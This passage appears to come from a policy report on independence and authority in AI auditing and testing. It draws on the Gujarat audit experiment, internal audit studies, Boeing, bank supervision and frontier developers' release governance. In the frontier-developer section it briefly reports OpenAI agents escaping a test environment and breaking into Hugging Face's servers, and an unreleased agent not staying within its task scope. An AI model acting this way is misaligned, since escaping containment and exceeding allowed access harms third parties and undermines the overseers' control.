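- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

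Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The table shows the share of readings for fine particles from boilers, an air pollutant, that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it).

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

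Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit. The repeat readings put 59% of them above it.

Other pollutants showed the same pattern. Across all of them, about 56% of repeat readings at plants under the old rules were within the limits, but the auditors reported that about 85% were. So 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

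Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the result can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

The plants also changed their behaviour. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator mostly reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because the estimate drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme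 1% of readings are capped.

### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The parts probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with some repeat readings. Auditors could also take a higher fee and keep inventing results if nobody checked their readings.

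The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors were also reporting higher readings from the start of the first year, so the bonus can't explain all of the increase.

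Repeat readings and bonuses are forms of supervision rather than independence, so the experiment shows that auditors report more honestly when someone other than the company they audit chooses them, pays them and also checks their work. Changing who paid them may not have been enough on its own.

### How far the result applies to AI

The old system in Gujarat looks a lot like the market for AI audits. The auditors were certified outsiders, but the plants they audited hired them. An employer who needs a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 is in much the same position as those plants. An auditor from outside a company is therefore not necessarily independent of it.

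The remedy also suits some AI tests. A second tester can use the same records to recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio, or the rate at which a credit model wrongly rejects people. This is easier than checking pollution, which may have changed by the time the second team arrives. A regulator could assign auditors to employers, pay the auditors from a levy and repeat one audit in five.

The Gujarat approach is harder to apply to a judgement such as METR's that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, because no second reading can establish the true level of that risk. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms with similar skills, while frontier AI has few qualified assessors, and they need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. They also think that reputation may keep auditors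 more honest in a market with few firms, though they doubt that this is enough without a regulator.

The 29% figure shouldn't be applied to AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up numbers, whereas an AI assessor who wants to please a client can choose an easy test or describe a serious fault mildly. This bias could be larger or smaller than in Gujarat, and it would be harder to detect. More honest reports might also change little in a place like New York City, where the law sets no minimum impact ratio.

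Credit ratings are a closer parallel because they depend partly on judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

### Competence and independence in internal audit

The evidence on internal auditors is more complicated. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013), a dissertation later published as a 2015 journal article, used survey data from the Institute of Internal Auditors to compare 617 American companies between 2000 and 2009. It scored each company's internal audit function on its size, its reporting relationship with the audit committee, its auditors' experience, certification and training, and whether the company used it to train future managers.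 It defined misconduct as credible allegations that executives had deliberately broken the law, identified from government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits.

In an average year, a company had a 9.9% chance of misconduct. For a company whose internal audit score was one standard deviation above average, the chance was about 2.3 percentage points lower, after allowing for the quality of its board, audit committee and outside auditor. When Ege divided the score into competence and objectivity, only competence was clearly linked to less misconduct. Companies caught in misconduct later hired more experienced and better certified auditors, but did not improve the auditors' objectivity more than similar companies did.

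Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) argue in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* that competence and independence work only in combination, because an auditor has to be able to find an error and also be willing to report it.

The study tested whether internal auditors need both competence and independence to improve a company's accounts, using survey answers from 189 heads of internal audit at large American companies in 2009. It measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit staff, on the assumption that better auditors cost more. It measured independence mainly by whether the audit committee or management had more influence over the auditors. It judged the quality of the accounts partly by abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash. If they are unusually large for a company's circumstances, managers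 may be manipulating the figures. The results supported the argument that neither competence nor independence was enough alone.

In earlier work by three of the researchers, 96% of heads of internal audit agreed that they reported to the audit committee. If nearly every company has the same formal reporting line, that line can't account for why some auditors do better than others. This helps to explain why other studies find little effect from independence. Abbott and colleagues warn that the reporting line may be only ceremonial. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI company's auditors are independent should therefore ask who sets their budget and who approves their plan, as well as where they appear on the organisation chart.

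Who appoints the head of internal audit may also matter. *CEO involvement in selecting CAE, internal audit competency and independence* found high-quality financial reporting only where the chief executive had no part in the appointment. In British companies, however, *Internal audit quality and earnings management* found that competence reduced the inflation of profits more than independence did.

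All four studies are correlational, so honest executives could be the cause of both the good auditors and the good results. Ege's measure also counts only misconduct that was discovered, and better auditors could affect how much is discovered. Accounting has settled rules that AI testing lacks, so in AI an unskilled auditor can more easily miss a fault and a skilled one can more easily explain it away.

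Given these studies, it is still hard to defend either an internal audit function that reports to the board but doesn't understand evaluations, or a highly skilled testing team whose findings managers can rewrite.

### Boeing's certification unit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has too few engineers to check every design itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to act on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing ran a unit of these employees. Boeing chose and paid them, and they reported to Boeing managers. Under the earlier system, the FAA appointed these engineers itself and they dealt directly with FAA staff.

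Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

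The committee also found that in 2013 Boeing staff discussed not presenting MCAS to outsiders as a new function, because calling it new could lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know.

None of this proves that more independent testers would have prevented the crashes. The 39% figure measures perceptions, and manufacturers' employees had done certification work for decades while flying became much safer. The FAA's own engineers were more independent, but they knew too little about MCAS to challenge it.

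Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and managers who interfere with a member's work can face penalties. Members can speak directly to FAA advisers. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical design features. In 2024 an expert panel that the law created found that Boeing's reorganised unit offered fewer opportunities for retaliation, though managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

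Validators at lenders and safety teams at frontier developers are in a weaker position than Boeing's unit, because most of them have no regulator that approves their appointment or protects them from their managers.

### Should bank examiners rely on internal auditors?

American bank supervisors have come to rely more on banks' own staff, whereas Congress made aviation regulators less dependent on company staff. When bank examiners find a serious weakness, they order the bank to fix it, and someone then has to confirm that the fix worked. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to leave that check to the bank's internal auditors unless the Fed had rated the audit function unsatisfactory.

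*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) revised the instruction in April. Examiners may now also test a fix themselves if the bank has no internal audit function or its auditors haven't checked the fix. Otherwise they assess the auditors' work and rely on it if it is satisfactory. They are not allowed to keep a finding open to see whether the fix lasts, but they can issue a new finding if it fails later.

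The old system had faults. *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, looked at 15 findings at large and foreign banks. Six came from reviews that compared several banks, and examiners took several months to close five of these after the banks submitted their evidence. Such a delay lets the problem get worse if the fix is inadequate, and keeps the bank waiting needlessly if the fix is sound.

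Before the April revision, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, objected in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025) that the plan would let banks decide for themselves whether a finding should be lifted. He noted that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large American mortgage companies, had sometimes accepted the word of the companies' internal auditors in the same way. In 2018 the regulator's inspector general warned that this practice could impair the regulator's assessments.

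Relying on auditors can also put them under more pressure. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* reports fears that business units will press audit teams harder as supervisors step back. One person told the publication that "everyone pays lip service to audits being independent". Managers have more to gain by influencing an auditor if the auditor's signature can end a regulator's order.

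The Federal Reserve's safeguard is to assess each audit function. The Federal Reserve OIG says a rough benchmark is one assessment every three years, and it suggests considering more frequent ones. An audit function could lose its best staff soon after a good rating and remain trusted for years. Examiners still read the auditors' evidence, but it may not show what the auditors failed to test.

Examiners could adopt a compromise suggested by the Gujarat study, accepting most of the auditors' conclusions and repeating a random fifth of the tests without warning. Banks would wait less, and auditors would know that examiners might check any of their conclusions. The current instruction appears to rule this out where the audit function has a good rating and has already checked the fix.

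For AI, the change matters most when examiners object to how a bank controls a model, for example because nobody validated it. The bank's own auditors would normally confirm the fix. Barr said the approach would not apply to consumer compliance, so examiners should still check the fix themselves if they find that a credit model treats applicants unfairly.

### A government tester can face pressure too

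A government laboratory depends on politicians, even though it doesn't depend on AI companies for fees or invitations. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the US Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new AI models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there.

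ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

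The centre has also had no permanent director since its last one resigned, and the director before that lasted only days. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Outsiders can't see its findings, so it now does badly on another of the five questions.

In the same month, the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy and, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), dropped its commitment to protect data from being suppressed, delayed or altered. Another letter, from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026), lists the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, among the department's scientific agencies. Both letters come from critics of the change, are mostly about census and economic data, and contain no evidence that anyone has altered an AI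 test result.

### Distance and knowledge

The auditors in Gujarat lost little knowledge by being independent, because an outsider with the right equipment can measure what comes out of a chimney. An AI tester often needs to know which data the developers left out, which tests they abandoned and which safeguards staff switch off when they are busy. Learning this takes months inside the company, and testers who stay that long may grow too close to the developers.

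A company can get some of the benefits of both familiarity and independence by having people close to the system do most of the testing and a second team with no stake in the result repeat a sample. The second team needs enough skill to notice a poor test, and the arrangement can't catch a fault that neither team thought to look for.

Researchers could measure the trade-off between independence and access by planting known faults in credit and hiring models, such as treating a missing credit history as a bad one, and assigning review teams to the models at random. Half the teams would work for the company's managers, and a central fund would choose and pay the rest. Within each half, some teams would get three weeks with the documents and others three months with the developers.

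The researchers would count the planted faults in each team's private notes to see how access affects what testers find. They would then count how many of those faults reached the final report with their original severity, to see how pay affects whether testers report honestly.

Such a study would need about 280 reviews, 140 under each form of payment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 29% to 15% in the share of faults that testers find but leave out. This assumes that each review covers one fault and that managers' own teams leave out 29%, matching the rate of false passes in Gujarat. These reviews could also test the effect of access. Testing whether independence and knowledge strengthen each other, as Abbott and colleagues' results suggest, would take more reviews.

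Banks and employers use enough models for a randomised trial of this size. There are too few frontier developers for one, but they could let researchers compare assessors' drafts with the published reports, or have a second team repeat a randomly chosen fifth of their safety tests.

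## Who can stop a release

A tester may find a serious fault and report it honestly, and the company may still release the model. What happens next depends on the tester's authority, which can take five forms:

- To advise is to give an opinion that the decision-maker can ignore.
- To demand information is to obtain records, test data or interviews whether or not the people who hold them agree.
- To escalate is to take a disagreement to the board without the permission of the managers involved.
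- To delay is to hold a release until the company meets a condition or a fixed period ends.
- To veto is to block a release until the person blocking it relents or someone more senior overrules them.

Suppose the imaginary lender plans to launch its credit model on 1 June, and on 25 May the testing team finds that it wrongly rejects 35% of good borrowers with short credit histories. If the team can only advise, the head of lending can read the report and still launch on time. If it can escalate, the directors will hear about the fault, though they may not meet before 1 June. If it can delay, it can hold the launch until the developers fix the model and it passes a retest. If it has a veto, it can refuse the launch even then, for example because it no longer trusts the data.

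The table shows what each role can usually do, though companies vary a lot.

| | Internal audit | Testing team | Ethics officer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand information | Yes, from anyone | Yes, about the models it tests | Seldom | Only what the contract allows |
| Escalate to the board | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | If the contract allows it |
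| Delay | No | Often, if policy requires validation first | Seldom | No |
| Veto | No | Seldom | Seldom | No |

A veto has little effect if the person who holds it knows little about the release. An executive who must sign off on every release but sees only the developers' summary will rarely have grounds to refuse.

A veto also fails if managers can launch without waiting for the review. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint safety board that reviewed major releases. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft denied this when The New York Times asked in 2024, then confirmed it after the story appeared. A lender can guard against this by setting its release software to reject any model that lacks the testing team's electronic approval.

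### Why internal auditors have no veto

If internal auditors had to approve each release, they would share responsibility for it. Suppose they approved the credit model in June and rejected applicants began to complain in September. The board would want to know whether the release process had worked, and the auditors would have to judge their own approval. They would have a reason to conclude that nobody could have spotted the fault.

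The IIA's standards presume that auditors cannot be objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous twelve months. An internal audit function that approved every model therefore could not audit any recent release.

Auditors who find a fault the day before a launch can only report it. The chief audit executive can telephone the chair of the audit committee, and the board can order management to wait. To speed this up, the board could adopt a rule that a serious audit finding holds a release for up to ten days while the committee meets. The committee, rather than the auditors, would still decide. But managers would have more reason to press the auditors for a milder rating, so the committee should also see the first draft of the finding.

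### Why an ethics officer may need one

Testers who object to a release can usually point to a failed test. An ethics officer who objects to a lending model because it finds desperate customers can offer only a judgement, since the model may pass every test and break no law. The head of lending can show the board a profit forecast, so the officer will probably lose unless the company has given the officer's judgement some formal weight.

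A veto could also give product managers a good reason to ask for ethics advice before their teams train a model, because they would know that the officer can block the launch. Ali and colleagues found that teams tended to ask only afterwards. Some managers may respond to a veto by hiding the problem instead.

The ethics officer would lose some independence by taking part in the release decision. This matters less than it would if internal auditors took part, because the auditors would still be free to examine the release and the officer's role in it. An officer whose post is modelled on the data protection officer's could not have a veto, because that post depends on other people making the decisions. A sensible compromise is to give the officer a veto over a short list of uses, such as products aimed at people in financial distress, and an advisory role in everything else.

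### Who decides at the frontier developers

The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Internal safety staff |
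| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | An "appropriate" governance body |
| Who can overrule them | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The board, which usually hears afterwards | Not specified |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little independence from the person it advises. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its chair and members for one year at a time. The chief executive or delegate can also decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by stalling. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August the company announced that it would revise the framework.

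It is less clear who combines the evidence on different risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, replying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In both accounts, different people lead the work on each risk, so the company relies on the head of safety to notice when several moderate risks add up to a serious one.

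At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has the strongest power to stop a release. When OpenAI set it up, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), whose decisions it would review. Later that year, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee that could delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*).

The committee gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have challenged the change, obtained several commitments in return for not objecting. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Its chair may observe meetings of the company's board but not sit on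 it. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders stand to gain. OpenAI can rewrite its own framework at any time, but these commitments would be harder to abandon because it made them to officials who can sue it.

The public does not know whether OpenAI's committee has ever used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a delay until the company met certain conditions, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release. The committee also depends heavily on management for information. Internal audit exists to solve this problem, which is especially serious for part-time directors who may have to decide within days.

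At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer approves relevant development and release decisions, interprets the policy and decides jointly with the chief executive whether a risk report is adequate. This authority comes close to a veto, but the policy's decision procedure doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, and its governance section doesn't require the board's consent to remove the officer.

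Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the directors, normally learn of a decision to release a model after the executives have made it. They must approve a risk report only if a major reason for going ahead is the "marginal risk" argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. This exception is sensible because almost any developer could use that argument to excuse almost any release. The trust can also demand an outside review of a report.

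The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if safeguards fell short, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which left the officer less to decide. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, and says that in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but an officer who wants to stop a release can no longer just cite a rule that requires a pause.

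Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can go on general release only after a governance body has found its safety case adequate. An earlier version gave examples of such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Neither version names a person accountable for the decision, so an outsider would struggle to work out who had approved a harmful release.

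### Releases that OpenAI delayed or stopped

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

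By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company planned to release the model soon but limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

Four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

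The August delay is good evidence that a written threshold can slow down an important product. OpenAI had defined the Critical level more than a year earlier, so its staff could debate the evidence without also debating whether a dangerous result should matter. But under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes such decisions, and neither case shows that anyone at OpenAI can stop a release that the chief executive wants. Both cases also came within three months of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another accident would have been very damaging then. The process would face a harder test if testers distrusted a model that management badly wanted in a year without a scandal.

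OpenAI also gave some staff the power to stop work during training and testing. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The lender could adopt a similar rule for launches, under which a failed test that nobody can explain by 1 June automatically postpones the release.

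Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for several months in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up competition between developers, but it did not yet have a responsible scaling officer. There seems to be no public case of that officer, or one of Google DeepMind's councils, blocking a release, though such a decision might never become public.

### Google's ethical AI leads

Staff who have no power over releases can still come into conflict with management over their findings. The best-known example is from Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a research team on ethical AI.

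In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and tendency to absorb prejudice from their training data. Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, set conditions for agreeing, and offered to work out a leaving date if Google refused the conditions. In December Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says this was a dismissal.

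Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the paper left out relevant research, including work on reducing the harms it described, and that reviewers had received it only a day before the deadline. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent to colleagues criticising its diversity efforts. Gebru's team answered that Google had not normally enforced its two-week review period. Thousands of employees and academics signed a letter of protest.

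Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly used a program to search old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said the purpose was to raise concerns about unfair treatment at the company. Google changed its procedures for reviewing research and handling senior departures, but did not publish the findings of its internal investigation.

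### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

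The three gave a longer account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe a different situation for each of them:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. The letter explains that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such work at the time.
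- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter maintains that managers knew about this work and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it. After opening a sensitive message by accident, Wang told the executive within minutes.

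The researchers also denied leaking information to the press. They had heard a rumour about a memo to the board, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them. They asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets, and a company that lets outsiders in has to be able to punish real leaks. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they have an interest in how people see them. They had feared that OpenAI might end its work with METR, but it did not, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

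Even if the company was right, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious. An engineer who doesn't know which conversations with METR would count as a breach of trust may avoid them all. A regulator should therefore ask for more than a company's assurance that it doesn't punish dissent. It could ask whether the rules were in writing before the alleged breach, and whether someone outside management examined the evidence before anyone was dismissed.

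### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after going without a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, makes it possible to test how much the vacancy explains the failure.

The bank had taken in large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90% of the deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had a strong reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew over $40 billion in one day.

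Most of the causes predated the vacancy. The bank had bought many of the bonds while it still had a risk officer, and it had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. Executives' pay depended on short-term profits and share performance, with no measure of risk. The board did not receive adequate information from management and did not hold managers to account. Examiners also rated internal audit less than effective.

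The bank also changed its measurements to make the problem look smaller. When its models showed too much interest-rate risk, it changed its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. It made similar changes after failing its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. A lender makes the same mistake when it downgrades a serious finding to "minor".

The Federal Reserve also blamed itself, because its supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and then slow to act. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

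The vacancy probably did some harm, because it came just as rates were rising and the bank most needed someone to argue for a change of course. But the bank had broken its limits for years with a risk officer in place, so filling the post sooner would probably not have saved it. A company that appoints an ethics officer or a head of testing should expect similarly little protection if managers can ignore that person's warnings or change what gets measured.

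### Protections that make authority usable

People with the right to object may not use it if their manager can fire them for it. The IIA's standards deal with this by giving the board a say in the removal of the chief audit executive. A company could extend this protection to the head of testing and the ethics officer by having the audit committee see the reasons for a dismissal and hear the employee's side before it takes effect. The protection would also have to cover budget cuts and reorganisations, since managers can use them to remove a post without firing anyone.

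Private meetings with directors work best when they are routine. If the head of testing sees the audit committee alone every quarter, managers can't infer from the meeting that something is wrong, whereas they could take a special request to meet as an accusation.

Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Staff can choose between several recipients for a report, at least one of whom is a director if it concerns the responsible scaling officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. After an outcry in 2024, OpenAI dropped agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

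These are company promises, but California's SB 53 legally protects some frontier developer employees who report concerns, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

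The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators. It would therefore do little to help a researcher in Korbak's position, who lost a job over communications with METR. This gap will matter more as more assessors start work inside AI companies. Legislators could close it by also protecting reports to evaluators whom the company has invited in.

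A tester at a lender would have to rely on more general laws. California protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. But a model can be unfair or unreliable without breaking any law. Whistleblower cases can also take years, so a tester may win compensation long after the release has caused harm.

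### Should anyone have a veto?

Critics of vetoes worry about giving one person so much power. The holder will take the blame for a harmful release but get little credit for a useful one, and so may refuse too often. If managers choose the holder, they can pick someone who never refuses. This can do more damage than picking an adviser who always agrees with them, because everyone else may treat the veto holder's signature as settling the matter.

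Requiring two reviewers to approve a release stops more bad releases but also blocks more good ones. Suppose each reviewer lets through 20% of bad releases and blocks 10% of good ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they would let through only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the bad releases, but they would block 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, of the good ones. In practice, both reviewers would probably read the same test results and miss some of the same faults, so more than 4% of the bad releases would get through.

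Supporters of vetoes reply that managers can and often do ignore advice. Axon's chief executive overrode the company's ethics board on Taser drones, and Silicon Valley Bank received many warnings before it failed.

For most companies, a power to delay is a good compromise. The lender's testing team could hold a launch for ten working days, during which only someone senior to the head of lending could overrule it. That person would have to explain the decision in writing, with a copy to the board. Managers could still launch against the team's advice, and a mistaken objection would delay the launch by two weeks at most.

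This is enough when a company can undo its mistakes. The lender can withdraw a faulty credit model and reconsider the people it rejected, even if some have already suffered from the delay. But a frontier developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Decisions like that justify a real veto, and a board committee is better placed to hold it than a single officer, provided it can question the testers without management in the room.

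## What each arrangement costs

Holding a launch for ten working days costs money, and so does every other way of checking an AI system. A company can face six kinds of cost:

- Salaries for auditors, testers or an ethics officer, plus taxes, benefits and bonuses.
- Tools and computing power, mostly for running tests.
- Outside fees for audit firms, certifiers and specialists.
- Staff time, because developers and managers have to find documents, give interviews and fix faults.
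- Delayed releases, which postpone the income from a product.
- Security risk, because everyone with access to a company's secrets could leak them.

Companies know what they pay in salaries and fees, but they rarely measure how much staff time AI assurance takes. One of the few published figures comes from the drug company AstraZeneca.

### The AstraZeneca audit

AstraZeneca, which then had about 76,000 employees, published ethics principles for its use of data and AI in November 2020. A year later it commissioned an audit of how far its staff had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months and interviewed 18 people for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022).

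AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated the audit, and an outside firm carried it out. The auditors reviewed how the whole company governed AI, then looked at selected projects in depth. They interviewed staff and read documents, but did not test any models. One employee said "I don't see what this has to do with AI", surprised that the questions were all about assumptions and paperwork.

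The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of AstraZeneca's staff time, equivalent to nearly four people working on it full-time. AstraZeneca also paid the outside firm a fee, which it did not disclose. About four full-time staff were also putting AI governance into practice across the company, according to *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022).

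The auditors found that parts of AstraZeneca still hadn't heard of the document that explained how to apply the principles. The company had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on managers to suggest which projects to examine. They also couldn't see how outside suppliers had trained their models. Much of the benefit seems to have come before the auditors arrived, because managers prepared for the audit by discussing the principles with their teams and setting up missing procedures.

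AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and three of the five people who wrote the second paper worked for the company. They had some reason to present the audit favourably, but they are open about what it left out. Mökander and Floridi call it "relatively light-touch" and say that an audit without technical tests can't verify what a self-learning system will do over time.

### Old forecasts for the EU AI Act

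The most widely repeated cost figures for the EU's AI Act are forecasts from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, estimated what a company with 100 employees and one AI product would spend on a quality management system and on getting the product approved.

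| | No quality system yet | Existing system to upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Yearly cost afterwards | €71,400 | €71,400, most of which the company would already be paying |

Most of the yearly cost is the salary of one full-time employee. The estimates came largely from one medical software expert at Philips, though six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought them the most realistic available.

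Renda and colleagues also estimated that meeting the Act's technical requirements would cost €29,277 a year for a system that cost €170,000 to build, or about 17%. They expected this to fall to about 11% by 2025 for companies that already did some of the work. They valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at the workshop considered too low.

The cost forecast for quality systems assumed that an outside body would check both the quality system and the product. Under the final Act, providers of credit and hiring systems do these checks themselves. Without the outside checks, the one-off cost for a company with no existing quality system falls by about a third, to between €124,900 and €224,900.

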